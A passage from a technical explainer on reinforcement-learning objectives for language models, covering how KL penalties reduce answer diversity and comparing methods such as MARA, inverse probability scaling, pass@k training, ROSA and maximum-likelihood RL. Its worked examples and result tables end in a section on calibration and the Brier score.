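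A weak penalty can also reduce variety among equally good answers if the network can't represent the ideal distribution. In Dymetman's example, the first three of five outputs are correct, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One candidate policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third output with probability 0.88. For any β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective, because its small gain in accuracy outweighs its large loss of variety. A policy that matched the reference proportions without errors would score higher than both. Dymetman argues that real networks often can't represent such a policy, so lowering β pushes them toward a few safe answers.

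### Raising the reward of unfamiliar answers

Since the rule gives the ratio at the optimum, a designer can choose rewards that make the ratio 1. This is the idea of Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose. From each batch, MARA picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Every answer y whose reward is at least some threshold then gets

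r(z) + β × (log ref(z) − log ref(y)).

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. With β = 0.1 and A as the anchor, A still gets 1 and B gets 1 + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3) = 1.05. This increase exactly offsets B's lower reference probability, so the optimum gives A and B equal probabilities and C a probability of about one in 100,000.

This is the log-ratio reward for reaching a known target distribution, but the designer no longer has to write the target down. To make all good answers equally likely, the designer only needs to recognize a good answer and look up its reference probability.

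In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to output 1 or 2, and either was correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was the more likely output from the start. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and were still nearly always correct.

The evidence from open-ended chat is less clear. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a reward model and evaluated it with a different one:

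| Method | Score from the second reward model | Functionally distinct answers | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored best on quality and on the count of distinct answers, with a standard error of about 0.25 on the count. But it didn't restore any of the lost distance in meaning between answers. In a third test, a model that designs drug molecules found 4% to 13% more unique high-scoring molecules with MARA.

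MARA equalizes the probabilities of exact texts, so if answer A has a thousand correct wordings and answer B has ten, its optimum gives A a hundred times as often. It also treats everything above its reward threshold as equally good, so a low threshold erases real differences in quality, while a high one excludes acceptable answers.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues directly remove the influence of an answer's popularity. Their inverse probability scaling replaces the reward r(y) with r(y)/π(y) and holds this score fixed while computing each update. In the example model, A gets 1/0.5 = 2, B gets 1/0.3 = 3.33 and C gets 0. The average is 2, so the update raises B's logit, leaves A's unchanged and lowers C's.

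They write the objective as the expected value of r(y)/π(y), but the probabilities cancel and leave the sum of all the rewards, which is the same for every policy. What the updates really climb is the concave goal

F = the sum over all outputs of r(y) × log π(y),

because the derivative of r × log π with respect to π is r/π. The method is therefore an instance of derivative rewards. When A and B score 1 and C scores 0, F is log a + log b. It is −1.90 for the example model, −1.39 for the even split and minus infinity for a model that always gives A. It also ranks policies in the same order as a × b, and so as the chance that two draws give both A and B.

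In general, F is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that exact training on logits converges to this point. When two answers have equal reward, log(a/b) now changes at the rate −2 × (a − b) instead of (a − b) × (1 − J), so any lead shrinks.

In practice, their algorithm estimates each probability by the answer's frequency in the group, with a floor to prevent extreme scores. Every correct answer that appears in a group then receives the same total credit, however often it appears, while a missing answer still earns nothing. Apart from the floor and GRPO's own adjustments, training with groups of G climbs only the first G terms of the series

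log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

This is a polynomial of degree G, as it must be for a score on G draws.

The main experiment used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some observations. It measured what share of all valid solutions appeared in samples from Gemma-3 4B.

| Method | Causal diagrams | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
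|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL, which also aims to match rewards | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

These are large gains, but they depend on the settings. The 44% for causal diagrams is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor. With groups of four, the method found 18%, barely more than GRPO.

The results on drug molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, the method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while the standard algorithm, REINVENT, found one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name, it found its first 100 after about 1,400 evaluations. In the runs by Sinha and colleagues, it did not find 100 in 5,000 evaluations. Part of the gap may therefore come from how Sinha and colleagues set up REINVENT.

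Computing frequencies also requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same. If every essay in a group is a different text, all have the same frequency and the scaling changes nothing. Exact repeats may never occur when outcomes vary continuously, so *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) adapts the approach to use densities.

### Entropy and other divergences

Adding α times the entropy to the penalized objective gives an optimum proportional to

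ref(y)^(β/(α + β)) × exp(r(y)/(α + β)).

The exponent on ref(y) is below 1, which brings the reference model's probabilities closer together. If α equals β, the exponent is one half, and the ratio of A's probability to B's falls from 1.67 to 1.29. Without a KL penalty, the reference model has no effect, and equally good answers become equally likely. Unequal rewards still produce exponential differences, because an answer's probability is then proportional to exp(r/α).

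*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives these distributions differently, by maximizing entropy among policies whose average reward is at least what ordinary penalized training achieves. The resulting policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(λ × r(y)), where λ depends on the required reward. On the three-answer prompt, requiring 95% accuracy gives A and B a probability of 0.475 each. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the KL distance from the reference model.

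They trained four models on preference data, then compared the diversity of the answers (an average over words, meaning and syntax) and their quality as judged by GPT-4o:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B: diversity | Quality | Llama-3.1-8B: diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 6.00 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.4 | 6.30 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| QEMPO, no KL limit | 42.9 | 6.54 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
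| QEMPO-KL | 42.5 | 6.43 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

QEMPO beat the ordinary penalty on both measures for all four models, though its lead in quality on the two larger models was within the variation between runs. On math problems, it was about as accurate as the ordinary penalty with one attempt and became more accurate by comparison as the number of attempts grew.

Another option is to change the divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two distributions and averages log(ref/π) over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) uses divergences of this kind as a form of rehearsal, by sampling from the initial model during training. It reports better results on math and database queries, with one attempt and with many.

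GX-Chen and colleagues are skeptical that forward KL produces variety by itself. They show that its optimum is proportional to ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, so tied answers still keep the reference model's ratio. Forward KL preserves much more variety than the usual penalty when answers are nearly tied. With rewards of 1 and 0.99 and β = 0.001, A is about 34 times as likely as B, compared with 37,000 times under the usual penalty. Li and colleagues instead want to keep the initial model's variety. Forward KL helps with this because samples from that model go on supporting B after the policy has almost stopped producing it, but it won't make B as common as A if B was less common in the initial model.

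### Diversity bonuses in a group

A developer can also reward variety in meaning directly, by giving each answer a bonus for its distance from the others in its group. GRPO weakens this bonus when it subtracts the group's mean. In a group of two, each answer is equally far from the other, so both get the same bonus and the subtraction removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that a group of four keeps one third of the bonus's intended effect and a group of eight keeps three sevenths. Multiplying the bonus by 3 for a group of four, or by 7/3 for a group of eight, corrects this.

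No such correction exists at any group size when the bonus multiplies quality, as in a method called DARLING. In a group of two, a pair of different good answers and a pair of identical ones both receive zero advantage. The same happens with inverse probability scaling. Two different correct answers score 2 each and two copies score 1 each, but subtracting the mean leaves zero in both cases.

### When variety favors worse answers

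The main objection to rewarding variety is that the bonus for an unusual answer can outweigh the reward for a correct one. With an entropy bonus of weight α, a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one when it is more than e^(1/α) times less likely, which is about 22,000 times for α = 0.1. One such answer may be harmless, but a prompt has far more possible wrong answers than correct ones.

Pan and colleagues ran into this problem in their math experiments, where entropy at first rose too far and the reward fell sharply. Their setting of λ = 250 suggests why. It makes a correct text more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely as a wrong one, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so the exact optimum would be gibberish too. They also tested Soft Preference Learning, a rival method that weights the entropy part of the KL penalty separately.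 It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's diversity and reduced its quality from 7.67 to 6.71.

Inverse probability scaling has a milder version of the problem. It gives no probability to wrong answers that score 0, but it spreads probability over mediocre ones. If one answer scores 1 and a hundred others score 0.1, the best answer gets a probability of only 1/11.

The simplest approach is to encourage variety only among answers that pass a quality test. MARA does this with its threshold. Pan and colleagues stabilized training by applying the entropy term only to correct outputs.

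A designer can instead set a limit on how much quality to give up. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) train a set of policies to behave as differently as possible while each earns at least a chosen fraction of the best achievable reward. One policy trains on the task alone, to estimate that best reward. Each of the others receives a reward that combines the task's reward with the derivative of the diversity goal. The weight on the task rises when a policy falls below the required fraction and drops when it is above. In one simulation, where the task's reward depended only on the height of a walker's body, the walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping.

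Users can also restore variety when generating text, without changing the trained model. Wang and colleagues generate each answer with both the base model and the post-trained model, switching between them at word boundaries. One of their rules uses the base model where its prediction of the next word is uncertain, since several continuations are then plausible, and the post-trained model elsewhere. Their best rule improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method of this type. The user can adjust the balance for each task, but has to run two models.

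Restricting variety to good answers requires a way to identify them. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies training without known solutions or a reliable grader, where developers often treat the model's most frequent answer as the correct one. If seven answers in a group are 12 and one is 15, the 15 may be a mistake that training should suppress or a second valid solution that it should preserve, and developers can't tell which from the counts alone.

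## The best of several attempts

When a program can check answers, a model doesn't have to be right every time. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. This procedure, best-of-N sampling, draws N independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its value is the expected score of the answer it keeps, which some papers call max@k, where k is the number of attempts. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, this value is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, or pass@k.

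Suppose a single attempt is correct with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For the example model, which gives a correct answer (A or B) 80% of the time, pass@2 is 0.96 and pass@4 is 0.998.

As p rises, pass@k climbs quickly and then levels off. Since p is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities, pass@k is a concave goal. For example, "always A" has a pass@2 of 1 and "always C" has 0, but a policy that gives A and C equally often has 0.75, which is above their average of 0.5. Best-of-N with graded scores is concave too, because the chance that the best attempt beats any given threshold follows the same formula.

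On a single prompt, pass@k ranks policies in the same order as accuracy, since it rises whenever p does. Over several prompts, the two rankings can differ. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average accuracy as a model that solves both half the time. With two attempts per problem, the first model solves 59% of them on average and the second solves 75%.

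With graded scores, keeping the best of several attempts can change which policy ranks higher, even on one prompt. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy that averages 6 points with one that averages 5. If the user keeps the better of two attempts, the first still averages 6 but the second averages 7.5, as would happen if the first always scored 6 and the second scored 0 or 10 with equal probability.

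### Which attempts earn credit

Differentiating the formula shows that the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p multiplied by

k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, interpret the second factor as the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. With four attempts, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.03 for one it solves 80% of the time.

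Training for pass@k gives A and B the same multiplier, so it does not make their probabilities more equal. In the idealized case with a separate logit for each answer, A's lead over B grows along the same path as in ordinary training, but much more slowly once the model is usually right. At 90% accuracy the multiplier for four attempts is only 0.004, and most of B's decline in ordinary training happens after that point. Pass@k therefore preserves variety mainly because it changes the model very little on problems the model already usually solves.

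To measure pass@k, a developer can draw n answers, with n at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimate is

1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k),

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. If eight of ten draws are correct, only one of the 45 possible pairs contains no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.978. Over many sets of ten draws from the example model, it averages exactly 0.96. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k draws, as the degree of the polynomial would suggest.

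Training also has to divide the credit for a group's result among its attempts. The simplest method gives every attempt the group's best score, so bad attempts share the reward of a good one. Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking". In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead give each attempt the group's best score minus the best score among the other attempts. If four attempts score 3, 7, 4 and 9, the last gets 9 − 7 = 2 and the others get 0, because removing any one of them would leave the maximum at 9. The subtraction doesn't bias the gradient, because the amount subtracted for each attempt doesn't depend on that attempt.

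When attempts are scored 1 or 0, a correct attempt earns credit only if all the others in its group are wrong, so most groups contribute nothing to training. In groups of four, exactly one attempt is correct 42% of the time when p is 0.25, but less than 3% of the time when p is 0.8.

Walder and Karkhanis use samples more efficiently by drawing more than k attempts and averaging this credit over every subset of k. With eight attempts and k = 4, a correct attempt gets 0.5 if it is the only correct one, 0.29 if there are two, and 0.01 if there are five. It gets nothing if there are six or more, because every subset of four that includes it then contains another correct attempt. Sorting the scores lets the developer calculate the average quickly, without listing the subsets.

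These credits are never negative, which leaves avoidable noise in the gradient. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a further baseline so that the credits in each group add up to zero. With one correct attempt out of eight, that attempt keeps its 0.5 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.07. The method computes each attempt's baseline only from the other attempts, which keeps the gradient unbiased. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the variance of the gradient by 77% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. Averaged over five math benchmarks, pass@256 improved by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

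### Gains over many attempts and costs for one

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce what a model achieves over many attempts. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The model's pass@1 on competitive programming problems rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. After training, the model almost never found some solutions that it had occasionally found before.

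Training for pass@k reverses this trade. Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on math and programming, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested them on new problems:

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained for one attempt | Pass@1, trained for eight | Pass@16, trained for one attempt | Pass@16, trained for eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, math | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, math | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
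| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) fell by about 2 to 4 points, and pass@16 rose by 5 to 11. On all four tasks, an entropy bonus at the best of several strengths gave a pass@1 within half a point of the one from training for eight attempts, but its pass@16 was about 4 to 7 points lower.

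The drop in pass@1 can be larger. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on competitive programming to maximize the best of eight attempts. On the test problems, pass@1 was 20.6%, compared with 26.2% after ordinary training, while pass@100 was 51.8% instead of 39.8%. The new objective made no clear difference on an easier math dataset. The same model already solved about 90% of those training problems within four attempts, so few groups contained exactly one correct attempt.

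On very hard problems, training for the best of several attempts may not reduce the success rate of a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis also used the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that these small models rarely solved. Ordinary training of Gemma2-9B stalled at a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@16 of 8%, while training for the best of eight attempts reached 27% and 45%. They attribute the difference to better exploration, because the model eventually found a solution to 84% of the training puzzles, compared with 12% under ordinary training.

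A developer can also change k during training. In one run, Walder and Karkhanis set k to 8 for the first 1,500 steps and to 1 after that. The final model did better than an ordinarily trained model for every k above 1 and no worse at k = 1.

### Majority voting

Best-of-N needs a way to identify the best attempt. For questions with a short answer, such as a number, a common alternative is to sample k solutions and return the most common answer. The value of a policy is then the probability that the returned answer is correct.

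Voting rewards agreement between attempts. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, where A and B are both correct but count as different answers. Each attempt is right 60% of the time, yet a vote over many attempts almost always picks C. If the model gave A all of B's probability, the vote would almost always be right. Pass@k would be the same in both cases.

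Voting can also make a model less accurate. If a model answers correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority of three attempts is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is about 0.65 when p is 0.6, but about 0.35 when p is 0.4. The function is convex for p below one half and concave above it, so the goal is neither convex nor concave overall.

Tang and colleagues train for voting with the same subtraction as before, crediting each attempt with the result of the vote minus the result without that attempt. When the leading answer is ahead by two votes or more, removing any one attempt would not change the outcome, so none earns credit.

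### When randomness pays

The best-of-N objective is concave, but with one known reward it gives no reason to randomize. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer gets the highest possible score on every attempt, so no policy can do better. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* because several papers present pass@k as a way to get variety.

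The number of attempts does matter while the model cannot reliably produce the best answer. In a toy problem from Walder and Karkhanis, a policy chooses a number with unavoidable random error. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero above that. With one attempt, the policy should aim well below 1 to avoid overshooting. With more attempts, it should aim closer to 1, since an occasional overshoot does little harm if another attempt lands just under the limit.

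Uncertainty about the reward changes the optimum itself. Suppose 60% of users want A and 40% want B, and the model can't tell which kind of user it is facing. Each user sees k attempts and is satisfied if one of them is the right answer. If the model gives A with probability a and B otherwise, the share of satisfied users is

0.6 × (1 − (1 − a)ᵏ) + 0.4 × (1 − aᵏ).

| Probability of A | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
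|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | **0.600** | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 60% | 0.520 | **0.760** | 0.933 |
| 53.4% | 0.507 | 0.756 | **0.939** |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.938 |

With one attempt, the model should always give A. With two, setting the derivative to zero gives 1.2 × (1 − a) = 0.8 × a, so a = 0.6. For k ≥ 2 attempts, the best ratio of A to B is 1.5 raised to the power 1/(k − 1), which approaches 1, an even split, as k grows.

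The result depends on finding the maximum for each user before averaging over users. A group with both answers satisfies everyone, so its true value is 1. Averaging first would give A a fixed score of 0.6 and B 0.4. The best of any group containing A would then score 0.6, and always giving A would be optimal again.

Randomness also helps only because the attempts are independent and the user sees all of them. A model that listed both answers in one response would satisfy every user without randomizing. If users see only one answer, a model trained for two attempts satisfies 52% of them, while one that always gives A satisfies 60%.

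### ROSA

GX-Chen and colleagues turn this into a training method called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). The developer specifies several reward functions and a probability for each, and ROSA maximizes the expected best-of-n score, averaged over the reward functions. In 2022, Koyamada and colleagues had already noticed that an uncertain reward makes random policies optimal for this kind of objective, but they used this fact to help agents explore.

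For the three-answer prompt, the developer could replace the single reward for correctness with two equally likely ones. The first gives 1 to A only, and the second gives 1 to B only. With n = 2, the goal becomes

F = a + b − ½ × (a² + b²),

where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. The derivative rewards are 1 − a for A, 1 − b for B and 0 for C. A wrong answer can therefore never score higher than a correct one, however rare it is, which is not true of an entropy bonus. The only best policy is the even split.

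The paper proves this for any number of equally likely reward functions, each with its own single correct answer. For every n of at least 2, the only optimal policy gives all of these answers equally often. The choice of n still affects training, because the goal becomes nearly flat around its optimum when n is large. With two reward functions, the curvature at n = 16 is less than 1% of that at n = 2. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping n between 2 and twice the number of reward functions.

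When the rewards are not equally likely, they give a formula for the optimum. If the probabilities of the rewards are α₁, α₂ and so on, from highest to lowest, the best policy gives answer i with probability

1 − (m − 1) × wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₘ), where wᵢ = αᵢ to the power −1/(n − 1).

Here m is the number of answers that the policy uses, which is the largest number for which every probability is positive. Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of users want three different answers. With two attempts, the best policy gives the first answer with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and never gives the third. With four attempts, the probabilities are 51%, 38% and 11%. So the 60% in the two-answer case is a coincidence. ROSA does not in general reproduce the shares of users, and with few attempts it can leave out a minority completely.

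According to the paper, ROSA's variety doesn't lower the expected reward. That is true when the rewards are equally likely and each answer satisfies one of them, because every mixture of those answers then has the same average reward. In the 60/40 case, however, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.52.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on three kinds of uncertainty. In a small task with two opposite preferences, one reward function rewarded numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded numbers with the opposite parity. The average reward was zero for every output, so ordinary training taught the model nothing. The model trained with ROSA satisfied each preference about half the time, and with more attempts, its outputs covered both.

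In a math task, four rewards each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall.

In the third test, eight judges graded a 2-billion-parameter model's math answers. Only six, three or one of them had the right solution, depending on the version of the test, and the model was not told which. ROSA held up better than ordinary training and better than two cautious rules, one using the lowest judge's score and the other the average minus the standard deviation. It also did better over many attempts on new competition problems. A cautious rule discards an answer that most judges reject, even if the one reliable judge accepts it, whereas ROSA trains the model to satisfy each judge with at least one of its attempts.

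ROSA needs more information than an ordinary reward provides. To get variety between A and B, the developer must first know that they differ and write a reward for each. A single test for correctness is only one reward, so there is no uncertainty about which reward applies.

### Maximum likelihood

Training for a particular k requires choosing k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines all of them. For a prompt with success rate p, the logarithm has the expansion

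log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The kth term is the chance that k attempts all fail, divided by k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the expected reward. Training with all the terms maximizes the average of log p, the log-likelihood of a correct answer, which is also the standard objective for a classifier.

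Ordinary policy gradients add up the updates from the correct attempts and divide by the total number of attempts, N. The new method changes only the divisor, using the number of correct attempts instead. On average, this gives exactly the first N terms of the series, so extra attempts improve the objective itself as well as reducing noise.

The objectives differ in how much weight they put on each prompt, compared with a weight of 1 for expected reward:

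| Success rate | Pass@8 | GRPO | First 16 terms | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | under 0.001 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | under 0.001 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves and prompts that it nearly always fails. The paper suggests that this may contribute to the loss of pass@k in ordinary training.

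Inverse probability scaling applies the same series to each correct answer separately, which balances A against B. Maximum likelihood here maximizes log(a + b), which depends only on the total probability of A and B and not on how it is split between them.

Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on about 50,000 math problems. The new method matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to get the same result. In a task with a million mazes, the new method did better with 16 attempts per maze than GRPO did with 128. The method currently works only with rewards of 1 and 0.

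Log-likelihood is a natural objective, but not necessarily the best one for a limited training run. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives log-likelihood. A higher γ puts more weight on rarely solved prompts, whose updates are noisy because they rest on few successes. It also makes the updates larger, so the effect of a bigger step can be mistaken for that of a better objective. Zheng shows mathematically that, for updates of equal size, the best γ can be below 1 and depends on which measure the developer cares about.

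### Best-of-N with a KL penalty

For tasks without a definite right answer, developers often measure a win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the reference model's. If users will apply best-of-N, the relevant win rate compares the best of N answers from each model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) maximizes this win rate minus the usual KL penalty.

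They prove that some ordinary reward, trained with the same penalty, has the same optimum. This reward is the derivative reward of the win rate, evaluated at the best policy. But finding the best policy requires the reward, so the proof doesn't directly provide a practical method. The practical version has three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward by replacing each answer's score with the share of the reference model's answers that it beats, counting ties as half.
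2. Transform the calibrated score u, for example into exp(10u).
3. Train as usual on the transformed score with a KL penalty.

If no two answers tie, calibration spreads the reference model's scores evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model. The right transformation then depends only on N and the strength of the penalty, and developers can search for it in a simple simulation. Transforming a calibrated score u into exp(10u) suits best-of-N, where middling answers rarely win, because moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 55 times as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

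Calibration keeps the order of the scores but discards the size of the gaps. If A scores 1, B scores 0.99 and C scores 0, their calibrated scores under the example model are 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10. The gap between A and B, which may be noise in the grader, grows from 0.01 to 0.40, while the gap between B and C shrinks from 0.99 to 0.25.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM-2, estimating each calibrated score from 100 reference answers. For the best of four answers, win rates were up to 3% higher than with the strongest competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The same approach can defend against an attacker who tries a harmful request many times and keeps the worst response, using a transformation that emphasizes the lowest scores. In that setting, win rates for the worst of four answers were up to 5% higher. A larger model judged the answers,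 and its verdicts matched human preferences about 77% of the time, so some of these gains may reflect the judge's biases.

### When the grader picks the wrong winner

Most of these results assume that the grader can recognize a good answer. Suppose instead that 1% of a model's answers are bad but get the top score from the grader. Best-of-N returns one of these whenever any appears among the N samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is the pass@k formula applied to bad answers instead of correct ones. It is 15% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 100.

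Training on such a grader makes the problem worse, because an overrated answer raises the group's maximum and so gets the credit that a good answer would otherwise have earned. Staying close to the reference model gives little protection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound of log N − 1 + 1/N on the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference model. For N = 100 the bound is only 3.6, yet most of the returned answers in the example are bad.

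Aminian and colleagues study a softer rule, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 makes every attempt equally likely. Suppose one of 16 answers is bad but scores 1.2, while the 15 good ones score 1.0. Ordinary best-of-N always returns the bad one, but with λ = 5 the softer rule returns it only 15% of the time. Their bounds and experiments show that softening helps most when the grader is poor. With an accurate grader, the same rule would sometimes pass over the best answer.

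## Calibration: a goal that is partly expressible

Someone who can't check an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. A model can state a confidence with each answer, and these confidences are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right. Or the model can vary its answers to the same question, giving each one about as often as it is likely to be right.

Suppose we change the three-answer prompt so that only one of A, B and C is correct, and their chances given the evidence are 50%, 30% and 20%. If a model always writes "A, 50% confident", its stated confidence matches A's chance of being correct. If a model instead answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the frequencies of its answers match the chances. A fixed reward can single out the first model but not the second.

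### Honest confidence as an expected reward

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Let q be the stated confidence, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is then −(q − z)². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p).

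Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For an answer that is right 80% of the time, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80%, 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

A grader who knows the correct answer can compute this reward from a single text. "A, 80%" scores −0.04 if A is right and −0.64 if it is wrong, whatever else the model might have written. The goal is therefore linear, and the best policy needs no randomness.

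Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p reflects the model's uncertainty about which. If the model gets 80% of a set of questions right and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, 80% is the best confidence to state for each answer.

### Why calibration error is different

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. This error depends on all the prompts together, and it fails the mixture test. Suppose two models always state 50% confidence, but one is always right and the other is always wrong. Both have an error of 0.5. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a model that states 50% and is right half the time, so its error is 0.

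Mixing never raises the average error, so minus the calibration error is a concave goal. Derivative rewards could optimize it, but they would sometimes reward mistakes. For example, if the answers marked "50%" are right 80% of the time, the derivative reward is 0.5 for a wrong answer and −0.5 for a right one, because more mistakes would bring the accuracy closer to 50%.

A low calibration error also doesn't make the confidences useful. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and half the questions are easy. If it always states 60% confidence, which is its average accuracy, its calibration error is zero, but its confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

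The Brier score does distinguish these cases. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, so it measures how informative the confidences are. Uncertainty is the overall variance of correctness, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

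| Stated on easy and hard questions | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.150 |
| 100% and 50% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Always 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.400 |

The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the average, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as a benchmark that a useful forecaster should beat. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extends the decomposition to other proper scores and to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

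The policy that maximizes a Brier reward is therefore calibrated, but the reward doesn't rank policies by calibration error. It gives the second row of the table a higher score than the third, and most users would probably prefer the second row.

### Calibration scores that reward honesty

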